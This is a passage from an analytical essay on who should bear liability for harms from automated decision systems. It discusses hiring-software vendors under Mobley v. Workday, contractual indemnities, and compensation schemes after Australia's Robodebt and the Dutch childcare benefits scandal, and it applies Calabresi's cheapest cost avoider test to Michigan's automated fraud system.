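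Both parties must assent to an agency relationship. The employer assents by signing a contract with Workday and uploading its job postings, and Workday assents by screening the applicants. The agent must also act on the other party's behalf, and Workday does this by screening applicants to meet the employer's hiring needs.

Finally, the agent must act subject to the employer's control, which is harder to establish when the system is opaque. An employer can tell a human recruiter to stop penalising gaps in a CV and watch whether she does, but it can't read a vendor's proprietary model or follow how the model sorts thousands of applications. Workday could argue that a supplier whose methods the customer can neither direct nor monitor is an independent contractor, not an agent.

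An earlier appeals court decision, *Miller*, had held that individual supervisors are not personally liable as agents, partly because employers already control them closely. Lin distinguished *Miller* because nobody alleged such tight control over Workday, so making Workday liable would not simply duplicate the employers' liability. Her reasoning adds to the difficulty, because when employers have less control over a vendor, being able to sue the vendor is more useful, but the vendor also looks less like an agent.

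Chang answers that the law requires a right to control, not constant use of it. Under the Restatement, someone can be an agent even if the other party has no right to direct their professional judgement. A client cannot dictate every legal judgement her lawyer makes, but the lawyer is still her agent. Employers hand over the moment-to-moment screening to Workday, but they keep the power to end its contract, reconfigure or switch off features, audit the results and overrule individual decisions. Chang calls this "Functional Control Inversion" and presents it as a name for Lin's reasoning, not a new doctrine.

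Any customer can drop a supplier, so the right to end a contract can't be enough to make the supplier an agent. The power to reconfigure or overrule the software is better evidence of control, but it also supports Workday's argument that its customers set up the features and make the decisions. Chang's answer works best when the employer could have intervened but in practice left the judgement to the software, as Mobley alleges.

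A test based on customers' control also gives vendors an incentive to limit that control. A company that let its customers adjust and audit nothing would have a better argument that it was not their agent. Applicants would be worse off with such a product, so a legislature that wants vendors to be liable would do better to leave control out of the test.

### Ranking software and mere tools

Chang would hold a vendor liable if its system has a real influence on the decision. This would cover software that ranks, scores or rejects applicants, but not a searchable database of candidates with no scores. The idea comes from Lin, who gave the example of an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by birth date and filter out everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker took no part in the employer's decision.

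In some rejections, Workday's software may do only what a spreadsheet could. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the Employee Relations Law Journal, points out that a quick rejection may just apply an employer's own "knockout" criteria. If a hospital requires a nursing licence and an applicant ticks "no", a rejection at one in the morning shows that a computer sent the email, but not that the vendor's AI assessed the applicant. Lin's definition of the collective excludes people screened only on criteria the employer chose.

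Chang also leaves out companies that publish a model for anyone to download. An employer that runs such a model itself has not asked the publisher to do anything on its behalf, so the employer alone would be liable. That is a sensible reading of agency law, but it means that whom an applicant can sue depends on how the employer obtained its software.

The hard case is a system that only recommends. Workday's Spotlight feature, which came with its purchase of HiredScore, measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and a recruiter decides what to do next. Chang thinks the vendor is an agent if recruiters are free to reject the recommendation but almost never do, because the recommendation then has the same weight as an automatic rejection. On this view, the vendor is not an agent if recruiters treat the recommendation as one consideration among several.

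Suppose the software rates 1,000 applicants "low", and recruiters open every file but interview only 10 people. The recruiters may be rubber-stamping the ratings, or they might have turned down nearly all of these applicants anyway. The employer could find out by hiding the ratings on a random sample of files. If recruiters who can't see the ratings interview 8 percent of the low-rated applicants, the ratings are keeping about 70 in every 1,000 from getting an interview. If they still interview 1 percent, the software has changed little.

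A high rate of agreement is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that the vendor took part in the decisions. Chang suggests that applicants could start with the vendor's own advertising, such as a claim that its product cuts recruiters' screening time. That seems a fair reason to let a case proceed, since a recruiter who spends much less time on each file is probably relying on the ranking.

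A human's final say should not by itself protect the vendor. Chang cites *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that a biased supervisor's act can be the legal cause of a dismissal even if someone else made the final decision. By analogy, a recruiter's approval doesn't make a biased ranking harmless when the ranking leads to a rejection. This approach is better than the one in *Rodgers v. Christie*, where the trial court thought a judge's freedom to ignore a risk score broke the causal link between the score and the harm.

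Chang's test could make it harder for applicants to sue as a group. If a vendor's status depends on how far recruiters followed its recommendations, it may differ from one employer to the next, and even between two jobs at the same employer. Workday now makes this argument against class certification. In 2025 Lin thought she could judge the system's effect on older applicants across the whole collective, however much weight particular employers gave it. Her approach would work better for applicants if supplying the ranking were enough to make the vendor a participant. The weight a recruiter gave the ranking would then affect only whether an applicant lost anything because of it.

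In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, applicants suing another hiring vendor avoided the agency question by relying on consumer-reporting law. People wronged outside employment can't use the agency test unless another statute covers agents. The test would therefore not have helped Patti Jo Cahoo against FAST Enterprises, even leaving aside the special position of vendors working for the state.

### California's rules and the federal retreat

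California adopted employment regulations in October 2025 that go further than Chang's test. They define an agent as anyone acting on an employer's behalf, directly or indirectly, "to exercise a function traditionally exercised by the employer", including when decisions are made "in whole or in part" through an automated system. A vendor could hardly escape this definition by showing that its software was only one part of the process. The definition also doesn't mention control, so a vendor gains nothing under it by making its product harder to inspect.

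With *Raines*, the rules come close to what supporters of this view want. The vendor is liable for its own part, even if the applicant has no good claim against the employer. Lin has applied California law to tools run from California, so a vendor based there may be liable to applicants in other states, though she decided only whether the claims could proceed.

A federal judge, California's regulators and Mobley's lawyers all arrived at much the same idea, but this is weaker evidence that the idea is sound than Chang claims. The lawyers were arguing for their client, and the regulators finished their work after Judge Lin had published her ruling. California's definition can show what a state is willing to adopt, but federal courts cannot use it to determine what Congress meant by "agent".

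Since October 1, 2026, employers in Connecticut cannot defend themselves against a discrimination claim by saying that they used automated technology, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Regulators may consider anti-bias testing but don't have to. Illinois has amended its human rights law to forbid the use of AI in employment decisions where it has a discriminatory effect.

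The federal government has moved the other way. In January 2025 the EEOC took down its guidance on AI and hiring, which had explained how disparate-impact rules apply to selection software. In April President Trump signed an order that made it federal policy to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" and told agencies to give such cases low priority. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for programmes that receive federal money.

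None of this changed the employment statutes, and applicants can still sue under them. The agency theory rests on the word "agent" in the statutes, so Chang is right that it doesn't depend on the EEOC. The age claim depends more on the EEOC, because Lin gave some weight to the commission's longstanding view that applicants can bring such claims. A court might give that view less weight if the commission changed its position.

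The federal government's retreat may do more damage outside the courtroom. A disparate impact shows up in statistics about thousands of applicants, but an individual usually sees only her own rejection. A public agency can investigate on behalf of people who do not suspect anything. Now more depends on private lawsuits, whose plaintiffs have to fight for data. The Workday applicants asked to see a full list of the company's customers so they could pick out the employers they had applied to. Workday objected, and HR Dive reports that Lin had it send an employer list to an administrator instead.

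### How contracts move the loss afterwards

Vendors might object that this kind of liability would cripple the software industry. Chang replies that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced agency liability for decades, and that contracts can divide the cost. The comparison with recruiters is only partly reassuring, since a single flawed model can affect applicants at thousands of employers. But that scale also lets a vendor spread the cost of a fix across many customers.

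Contracts divide the loss mainly through indemnity clauses and through liability caps, which limit how much one company can recover from the other. The law firm Fisher Phillips already advises employers to demand contractual assurances about discrimination, and Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* recommends reviewing indemnities, warranties and rights to audit the software.

A contract that moves the loss from the vendor to employers need not weaken prevention. Suppose a vendor could remove a bias from its software for $200,000, and the bias would otherwise lead to $1 million in damages across 100 employers. If the vendor has to pay the damages, it fixes the software. If the employers have instead agreed to cover the vendor's liability, each expects to pay $10,000. The vendor can then fix the software and charge each employer $5,000 more for it. Each employer saves $5,000 and the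 vendor makes $300,000 after paying for the fix, so the vendor removes the bias under this contract too.

This works only if employers know about the risk and believe the fix works. Otherwise they won't pay extra for it, and a vendor with a full indemnity has no financial reason to make it. This problem is more likely when the employer has little bargaining power. A large employer can insist on test results and audit rights, while a small one usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms. The small employer may then take on a risk it can't measure or reduce. Those terms might do little harm if it understood them and paid a lower price in return.

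Applicants need their own claim against the vendor because its contract with the employer may cap its liability. Suppose applicants can sue only the employer, which pays $1 million because of a flaw in the vendor's model, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at $50,000. The employer bears the other $950,000, although only the vendor could have corrected the model. The cap does not bind applicants who sue the vendor directly. The contract could still require the employer to indemnify the vendor, however, which would leave the vendor with less reason to prevent the harm.

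Insolvency causes a different problem. Suppose a start-up vendor with $100,000 in assets promises to cover all of an employer's losses, and a $300,000 test would prevent $2 million of harm to applicants. The vendor skips the test because it can't lose more than $100,000, and the employer skips it because it trusts the promise. If both are liable to the applicants, the applicants can at least collect from the employer, whereas they would share at most $100,000 if the law let the employer transfer all its liability to the vendor.

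An employer that remains liable has a reason to check whether its vendor can pay, or to require insurance, and an insurer would also have a reason to ask for the test. Similarly, a vendor that relies on indemnities from its customers has to pay in full when one of them goes bankrupt, so it can't ignore how financially weak customers use its software.

Legislatures could ban indemnities, as the Future of Life Institute's model bill would do for frontier developers that shift their liability onto other businesses. A ban would go too far for hiring software, because some indemnities put the loss on the company that caused it. If an employer adds its own filter for recent graduates and older applicants sue the vendor, the vendor should be able to recover its costs from the employer. A narrower rule would let each company demand indemnity for the other's settings and mistakes, but would bar a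 vendor from passing on the cost of bias in its own ranking.

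## The view that the public should pay through a compensation scheme

Suing a vendor, an employer or an agency takes money, evidence and time, and many people with a good claim never sue. A compensation scheme would pay them without a lawsuit. They would apply to a fund, or the government would identify them from its own records, and they would not have to prove that a caseworker or a software company had been careless.

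A compensation scheme is most attractive when many people each lose a little. Suppose an agency wrongly takes $600 from each of 50,000 people. Together they have lost $30 million, but a lawyer charging $300 an hour would use up one person's claim in two hours. A class action can pool the claims if a law firm is willing to pursue it for years, but the payments may still be tiny. Australia's government used an automated program called Robodebt to demand welfare repayments that many people did not owe. It refunded the money, but about 45 percent of those who also received compensation under the first settlement got less than $100, according to SBS's *The Robodebt inquiry made this 'reluctant' call on victims' compensation*.

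Blame can also be spread across many years and offices. Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019 and involved two departments and several ministers. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) lists four public bodies that failed to hinder it, including the ombudsman and the tribunal that heard benefit appeals. A claimant who had to work out which of these failures cost her $600 would probably give up.

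When the state is the deployer, taxpayers usually pay even if the victims sue, as they did in Michigan. A lawsuit also adds its own costs. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) approved the latest Robodebt settlement, which provides $13.5 million for legal costs and a $35 million commission for the company that financed the litigation. A statutory scheme could have avoided most of these costs.

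### How a no-fault scheme works

No-fault compensation schemes suit welfare agencies better than employers. A claimant does not have to prove carelessness, but she still has to show that the decision was wrong and that it harmed her. This is fairly easy when a welfare agency wrongly says she owes it money, because the agency can recalculate the debt from payslips. A job applicant rejected by biased software usually can't show that she would otherwise have got the job, so a fund would have to pay every rejected applicant or guess which ones would have been hired.

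Legislators also have to choose between paying everyone a fixed sum and assessing each person's loss. A fixed sum is quick, but gives the same amount to someone who had a bad month and someone who lost her home. Assessment is more accurate but slow, and claimants may have to find old records or describe painful events to a stranger.

The money can come from general taxation or from a levy on the organisations that create the risk. Legislators must also decide whether people covered by the scheme can still sue. New Zealand's accident scheme, which began in 1974, pays for injuries regardless of fault and in return bars most lawsuits seeking compensation for them. This exchange is reasonable if the payments are adequate, but bad for somebody with large losses and a strong case.

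In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) considers a similar scheme for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The "stick" is the threat of lawsuits, and the "carrot" is immunity for companies that accept audits or disclose how their systems work. The "net" is a no-fault fund, which would only have to verify that harm had occurred and was of a type the fund covered, such as an unauthorised payment.

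Haykel's precedents include no-fault car insurance in twelve states and the American vaccine injury programme, which has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s. Both deal with fairly well understood injuries. There is much less data on harm from AI agents, so a fund might charge its contributors far too little or far too much. If joining were voluntary, the developers with the safest systems might stay out to avoid subsidising the others. Haykel suggests collecting reports of AI failures and starting with pilot schemes in narrow fields, such as automated administrative systems. A benefits agency would suit a pilot because it can count the decisions it later reverses.

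The report also describes hybrids, such as no-fault car insurance that lets people with severe injuries sue. Another is the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, and then tries to recover the money from the polluter. A similar fund would suit benefit claimants well, because they would get paid quickly and a careless agency or vendor could still be made to pay. Haykel also suggests giving developers immunity if they accept audits and join a compensation scheme. The people affected would have no say in that bargain, and they would lose money if the scheme paid less than a court would have awarded.

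### Robodebt's arithmetic

Robodebt was not AI in the current sense. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. Robodebt's central error was to spread each total evenly over the period and compare the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earns 13,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, then loses her job and spends the second half on benefits. She correctly reports no earnings for those 13 fortnights. The system divides $13,000 by the 26 fortnights in the year and treats her as earning $500 in each. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100, the system calculates an overpayment of $200 a fortnight. Over her 13 fortnights on benefits, that adds up to a debt of $2,600 that she doesn't owe.

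The government then asked her to explain the difference, and if she did not provide enough information, it raised a debt against her. It collected debts by cutting later benefits, seizing tax refunds and taking money from bank accounts. According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

Officials had plenty of warning. In 2014 a government lawyer advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law. The same year, the department's own analysis found that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. Some of those people may still have owed money, but a careful agency would not have gone ahead after such a result. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing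 income would not change.

In July 2023, a royal commission led by Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". It concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017, when the problems became apparent. Instead, the government kept it going for almost three more years.

### Refunds and two settlements

In 2020 the government decided to cancel the debts and refund what it had collected. That November it agreed to settle a class action for $112 million. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this sum as covering interest and legal costs. The settlement did not pay people separately for distress, illness or missed rent.

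The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the class action's lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully and would probably cause harm, or were recklessly indifferent to both. In 2024, two members of the class sought to appeal against the first settlement. The government agreed in September 2025 to pay up to another $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation, and Beach approved the agreement in June 2026.

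Although it came from a lawsuit, the new settlement works much like a compensation scheme. People the government took too much from can accept a fixed $1,750 without further evidence. Those who repaid nothing, or who owed at least as much as they had paid, can get $1,000 if they show that the unlawful debt caused them some loss. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may award up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

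Holmes had rejected a scheme. She reached the "reluctant conclusion" that no set of criteria could cover everyone. In her report, quoted in The Conversation's *Victims now know they were right about robodebt all along*, she predicted that the cost of examining each person's circumstances would be "astronomic". She thought it better to spend the money on higher benefits. Kristin O'Connell of the Antipoverty Centre, a welfare advocacy group, objected that some victims no longer received benefits.

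The settlement suggests that Holmes was too pessimistic. The law firm administering it estimates that administration will cost about $57 million. SBS puts the number of registered claimants at about 125,000, so that is about $455 each. Fixed payments keep the cost down because only people who want more have to document their losses. Those people will also wait longer. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives October 2026 to March 2027 for the fixed payments and mid-2028 for the first assessed payments, 13 years after Robodebt began.

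Taxpayers are funding all of this. Refunding money the government had no right to take is not really a loss to them, but the two settlements could cost them $660.5 million. The officials responsible are not contributing to the settlement. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports on six people referred by the royal commission. The commission found that two engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading officials during work on the Cabinet submission and the other by intentionally misleading the ombudsman. It cleared the other four of corruption. It did not refer anyone to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

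Three contracted debt collection companies also earned $11.6 million for pursuing nearly 300,000 of the Robodebt debts and faced calls to return the money, according to The New Daily's *Call for debt collectors to pay up as Robodebt fallout grows* (2023).

### The Dutch risk model and the recovery rule

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a risk model that learned from past cases. The tax administration, which paid parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare, used the model from 2013 to help choose which applications to check. The model gave each application a score, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the model's output did not show why an application had scored highly.

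Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves and be able to prove it, and a separate rule applied when their paperwork was incomplete. Suppose a year of childcare cost €10,000, the allowance covered €9,000, and a mother could prove that she had paid only €600 of her €1,000 share. Under a proportionate rule, the tax administration would recognise 96 percent of the cost and take back 4 percent of the allowance, or €360. For years it took back the whole €9,000. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, accepted that reading of the law until October 2019.

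The model and the rule caused different harms. The model exposed foreign nationals to extra suspicion and delay, which was discriminatory even if their papers were in order. The rule turned small gaps in paperwork into ruinous debts, including for parents investigated for reasons unrelated to the model, such as using a childcare agency that officials suspected of fraud.

A more accurate model could have made the financial harm worse. Suppose officials check 1,000 applications. If a random selection contains 100 with small gaps and an accurate model's selection contains 300, the model triples the number of families who lose their whole allowance. Making the developer pay for bad predictions would not have fixed this. A compensation scheme can pay for the whole loss without working out how much of it the model caused.

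### The €30,000 payment

In December 2020, days after a damning parliamentary inquiry, the Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. Parents could receive the €30,000 after a quick initial check, and a fuller review of their file could then increase the amount. Those whose actual losses were even larger could apply for additional compensation.

About 69,500 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023. According to government answers published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026), about 60 percent of recognised victims received €30,000 after the full review and the rest received more. The average payment was about €40,400. By the end of 2025 the state had paid more than €1.7 billion in these payments, which implies roughly 42,000 recipients. This total excludes compensation for additional losses and separate help for the victims' children,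 so the whole operation costs more.

The government took until the end of 2025, five years after its promise, to finish nearly all the full reviews, and some parents were still waiting for decisions on their additional losses. The size of the €30,000 minimum payment probably added to the delay, because officials had to decide carefully who counted as a victim. They seem to have turned down around four in ten applicants.

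A high minimum also means that some people receive much more than they lost. A parent who lost €2,000 gets 15 times that amount. When asked in parliament how often compensation exceeded the actual loss, the government gave figures for what it had paid, not for what parents had lost. In July 2026 the state secretary for finance acknowledged that press reports of possible overcompensation had rightly raised questions (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2026). But the alternative, measuring every family's loss before paying anyone, would have made families in debt wait. The payments were also partly an apology. The government's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), lists recognition of the injustice as one of the operation's aims.

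The public paid in this case too. In 2021 the Dutch data protection regulator fined the tax administration €2.75 million over its use of nationality data, but the fine only moved money from one part of the state to another.

### Who gets paid, and how late

Both governments paid many people who would never have sued on their own. Australia could use its own records to identify the people it owed refunds. Its first settlement did not require people to register, but the second did. The 125,000 who registered are at most 29 percent of the 433,000 with unlawful debts. One class member objected that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they had to register. A scheme could avoid much of this problem by sending everyone in the agency's records a fixed payment and asking only those with larger losses to apply.

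Neither government offered compensation until it was under heavy pressure. Australia stopped raising debts from income averages alone in November 2019, the month the class action began. The larger settlement came only after a change of government and a royal commission. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, blamed the "heartless and disastrous policies" of the previous government. Ministers are probably more willing to pay generously when their opponents made the mistake.

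Compensation schemes are not necessarily quicker than lawsuits. If legislators create a fund only after a scandal, victims must first wait for somebody to prove wrongdoing, which in Australia happened partly through litigation. A permanent fund, set up before an agency starts using a system, could pay a claimant as soon as she won her appeal against a false debt. She should keep the right to sue, since a government that controls both the system and the fund might otherwise deny that anything was wrong. But lawsuits don't always reveal the truth either, and the first class action ended without many of the documents that the royal commission later published.

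### Keeping a reason to prevent errors

An agency has little reason to fix a bad system if taxpayers cover its mistakes. In Australia, officials also had a reason to keep one such system, Robodebt, running. The government expected the package of measures that included it to save $1.7 billion over five years, and senior officials knew how much ministers wanted those savings.

One solution is to charge compensation to the budget of the agency that made the mistake. But the agency may then save money by cutting the staff who answer claimants' calls, which would harm the same people again. It would be better to deduct the expected compensation from the system's projected savings before anyone approves it.

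Suppose an agency plans to collect 100,000 debts averaging $2,000 each, or $200 million in total, and a trial shows that 40 percent of the debts are false. The agency would have to refund $80 million. Paying each wrongly accused person a further $1,000, if the law required it, would cost another $40 million. The plan would then bring in at most $80 million, before the cost of running it. This estimate depends on an honest trial, which an agency eager for savings might not hold. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies document the assumptions behind such estimates and give them to the finance department to test.

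Another solution is a levy on deployers, but each deployer's levy has to depend on its record. Suppose nine agencies each cause $300,000 of harm a year through false accusations and a tenth causes $1.2 million. Under a flat levy covering the $3.9 million total, each pays $390,000. The tenth agency could halve its errors for $200,000 and prevent $600,000 of harm, but its levy would fall by only $60,000, so it has no financial reason to make the change. If each agency paid for the harm it caused, the tenth agency's levy would fall by the full $600,000, and it would make the change.

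A levy on AI developers would leave larger gaps than a levy on deployers, which could cover any system that makes decisions about people, whoever built it. Robodebt began as an idea inside a government department and relied on simple averaging, so a levy on AI companies would probably have missed it. Developers could still contribute if the fund could recover money from a vendor whose software was at fault.

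Recovery would rarely repay the whole cost. Even if Australia's debt collectors returned all $11.6 million, that would cover less than 2 percent of the two settlements. Officials could pay far less than the debt collectors. The threat of personal bankruptcy might also make honest officials afraid to approve anything. Limiting recovery to officials who knowingly or recklessly broke the law would reduce that risk, but investigators would still need usable evidence. Key admissions in the Australian investigation were not admissible in criminal proceedings, so an inquiry that is good at finding out what happened may make it harder to punish anyone for it.

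A vendor is a more promising target for the fund to sue, because it earned money from the system and can insure against claims. The fund would also be a much stronger opponent than a single benefit claimant, because it could compare thousands of errors, get records from the agency and afford to sue over losses too small for each victim to pursue alone.

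## Who can prevent the errors most cheaply

Managers of a compensation fund, like courts dividing a loss, need a way to decide which errors a vendor should pay for and which an agency should. One well-known answer is to charge whoever could have prevented the errors at the least expense. Supporters of deployer liability tend to think that is the agency, because it decides what to do with a flag. Supporters of developer liability point out that a developer can correct a model once for all its customers. The two sides disagree partly about facts, which differ from one system to another.

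### Calabresi's test and a simpler version

Yale law professor Guido Calabresi proposed this approach in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and their prevention as far as fairness allows. Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that he also counted the costs of spreading losses and administering the system. Most lawyers remember the part about accidents and prevention, and look for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Making that party pay gives it a reason to take precautions that are worth their cost.

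In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) proposed a test that is easier for courts to apply than Learned Hand's test for negligence. Under Hand's test, a court compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. Under the 1972 test, the court only decides which party is in the best position to make that comparison and act on the result. That party then pays for the harm, whether or not a worthwhile precaution existed.

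The party that pays needs both the knowledge to recognize errors and the power to prevent them. A caseworker who can see that many flags are false, but has to follow them, lacks that power. Calabresi and Hirschoff compare their test to the reasoning of another scholar, who thought hospitals and blood banks should be strictly liable for hepatitis from transfusions. A patient in an operating theatre can't investigate the donor, but a blood bank can change where it gets its blood.

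### Why it matters who can bargain

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase explained when the choice of payer makes no difference to safety. One of his examples was a railway that set fire to farmland. Suppose a spark guard costs the railway $100 and would save a farmer $300 in burned crops. If the railway has to pay for the crops, it fits the guard. If it doesn't have to pay, the farmer can offer it $200 to fit one, and both gain. The crops are safe either way, but the farmer is better off when the railway has to pay for the damage.

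This works only if striking the deal costs little. In *The Coase "Theorem"*, Edmundson discusses a railway with several property owners along the line, who would find it impractical to organise such a deal. He explains that Coase's reasoning then favours letting them sue the railway.

Benefit claimants are even less able to bargain than the property owners. Suppose false flags at one agency cost 20,000 claimants $10 million a year, or $500 each on average. Having staff review every flag would cost $3 million and prevent 80 percent of the harm. Review would save the average claimant $400 and cost $150 per claimant. If the claimants could all meet and negotiate at no cost, they would pay for the review themselves, even if the agency owed them no compensation.

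Claimants don't know one another, few of them expect a false accusation, and each would rather let the others pay for the review. If finding and signing up each claimant cost more than $250, that would use up the whole $5 million gain from the review. An agency that owes nothing for false flags will therefore probably skip the review, while one that has to pay for them will spend $3 million to save $8 million.

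The vendor and the agency, unlike the claimants, already have a contract. If the law charges the wrong one, they can correct the mistake when they next negotiate. It therefore matters much more whether the claimants or the organisations pay than which organisation does. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Douglas Melamed similarly advised that, in uncertain cases, the law should charge whoever can most cheaply persuade the right party to act.

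### One agency, then forty

Suppose the vendor could also recalibrate its software for $2 million, which would prevent half of the $10 million of harm. Claimants could each spend $400 on appeals, which would prevent 60 percent of it. The yearly results are:

| Who acts | Cost | Harm prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor recalibrates | $2 million | $5 million | $3 million |
| Agency reviews flags | $3 million | $8 million | $5 million |
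| Claimants appeal | $8 million | $6 million | −$2 million |
| Vendor and agency both act | $5 million | $9 million | $4 million |

The agency can prevent the errors most cheaply. Appeals are wasteful here because each claimant would spend $400 to avoid an average of $300 in harm. Adding recalibration to staff review is also wasteful, because only $2 million of harm remains after staff have reviewed the flags, and the vendor would spend $2 million to halve it.

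Now suppose 40 such agencies use the same software. The total harm is $400 million, but one recalibration still costs $2 million. If only the vendor acts, it prevents $200 million of harm, for a net saving of $198 million. If only the agencies act, they spend $120 million to prevent $320 million of harm, for a net saving of $200 million. If both act, recalibration first cuts the harm to $200 million, and the agencies' review then removes 80 percent of what is left. This prevents $360 million of harm at a cost of $122 million, for a net saving of $238 million.

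A court looking for a single cheapest avoider would still name the agencies, because with these numbers review alone comes out $2 million ahead of recalibration alone, however many agencies there are. But recalibration saves each agency that already reviews its flags another $1 million, so it is worth adding once there are three or more agencies.

Making only the agencies pay can produce the right result if they can contract with the vendor. The vendor could charge each agency $100,000 for the recalibrated version, collect $4 million and keep half of it as profit. Each agency would gain $900,000 by buying the new version, but would buy it only if it believed it worked. Making only the vendor pay requires a more difficult contract. After recalibrating, the vendor could offer each agency $3.5 million to review its flags, since this would save the vendor $4 million in compensation. But it would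 have to check that caseworkers in 40 offices were actually reading the files.

If contracts fail, the law has to give both the agency and the vendor a reason to act, and splitting each loss equally would not do that. After recalibration, review costs an agency $3 million and prevents $4 million of harm. An agency that pays for only half of the harm would spend that $3 million to save $2 million, so it doesn't review. It has to bear more than 75 percent of the loss before review saves it money, whereas the vendor has a reason to act if it bears a little over 5 percent.

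A court is unlikely to be able to determine those percentages. A simpler rule would make each agency pay its claimants in full and let it recover from the vendor the losses that a worthwhile recalibration would have prevented. A vendor that skipped the $2 million recalibration would owe the reviewing agencies $40 million. Claimants would not have to wait while the agencies and the vendor argued about the software. An indemnity clause could still weaken the vendor's incentive to recalibrate.

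### What each party in Michigan could have changed

Nobody worked out what each precaution would have cost in Michigan, but the federal lawsuit *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises* produced a lot of evidence about what each party knew and controlled.

The consultant, CSG, helped the state write its request for bids. According to the March 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the request called for software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". The software also had to decide cases by itself when someone had not answered a questionnaire.

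Judge David Lawson's opinions differ on whether CSG recommended full automation. In the March 2021 opinion he wrote that it had. Three months earlier, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, he had found that CSG did not recommend relying purely on automated decisions. CSG had suggested that an examiner review each decision the software proposed. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, which would have discouraged disagreement.

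CSG also proposed income spreading. If an employer did not respond and a claimant gave no credible figures, the agency would average her earnings over the period, as Australia did with Robodebt. Khadija Cole, a plaintiff, received a notice saying she had earned exactly $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014. The agency demanded $24,530, most of it as a penalty. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency during her bankruptcy, so the accusation may not have been false. But few people earn the same amount to the cent every week for three months, and anyone who read the notice could have asked where the figure came from.

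Some of CSG's advice would have helped claimants. CSG told the agency to make clear in the questionnaire's title that the inquiry was about fraud, to explain that the employer had supplied evidence, and to state how much money was at stake. The agency did none of this, but it did follow CSG's advice to offer fewer innocent explanations. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the penalties were too harsh, though that hesitation had probably protected some honest people.

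FAST configured almost every part of the system and trained the agency's staff to use it. It had also promised that its letter templates would meet legal requirements for delivery. But the agency wrote the rules for determining who had committed fraud, and one of its managers testified that the agency alone controlled them. Witnesses disagreed about whether FAST's employees had helped write the questionnaire. FAST could have warned the agency that treating silence as fraud was dangerous, but it could not have changed the rule without the agency's consent.

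Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had once run the agency and later led its policy unit, testified that he had recommended against using the decision trees to find fraud and had wanted findings to rest on substantial evidence. The court could not tell whether he had said this to Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, to her predecessor, or to both. But he never reviewed whether income spreading was legal, and in 2015 he drafted the agency's letter to the U.S. Department of Labor defending automated decisions.

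Moffett-Massey had the final say over forms and changes to the system. In August 2015 she had the automatic fraud decisions turned off, after staff told her the software was finding fraud too often. The agency could therefore have stopped the errors earlier, without any new technology, if its managers had looked at the results.

In one sense the claimants had the easiest precaution to take, because answering a questionnaire takes a few minutes. Patti Jo Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. But the agency was asking about benefits from up to six years earlier, and it posted some questionnaires to addresses that claimants had left. The dissenting judge in the 2023 appeal (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, reprinted by FindLaw) noted that the word "fraud" did not appear anywhere on the form. Three of the eight answers led automatically to a fraud finding, and the software ignored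 any written explanation unless the claimant had ticked "Other".

A claimant who doesn't know what a form is for can't weigh ten minutes of her time against a bill for tens of thousands of dollars. The agency knew what an unanswered form would lead to, and it could change the rule. The 1972 test improves on a simple search for the cheapest precaution because it considers who can make that comparison and act on it.

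Human review would have helped only if the agency had also changed its rules, because staff could apply the same decision trees as the software. The agency needed to treat an unanswered questionnaire as a reason to look further, not as proof. FAST could not have fixed this for 40 agencies at once, because the rule was Michigan's own. CSG, by contrast, could have avoided its part in income spreading at no cost by not recommending it. A consultant can also give the same bad advice in several states.

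### How many accusations were false

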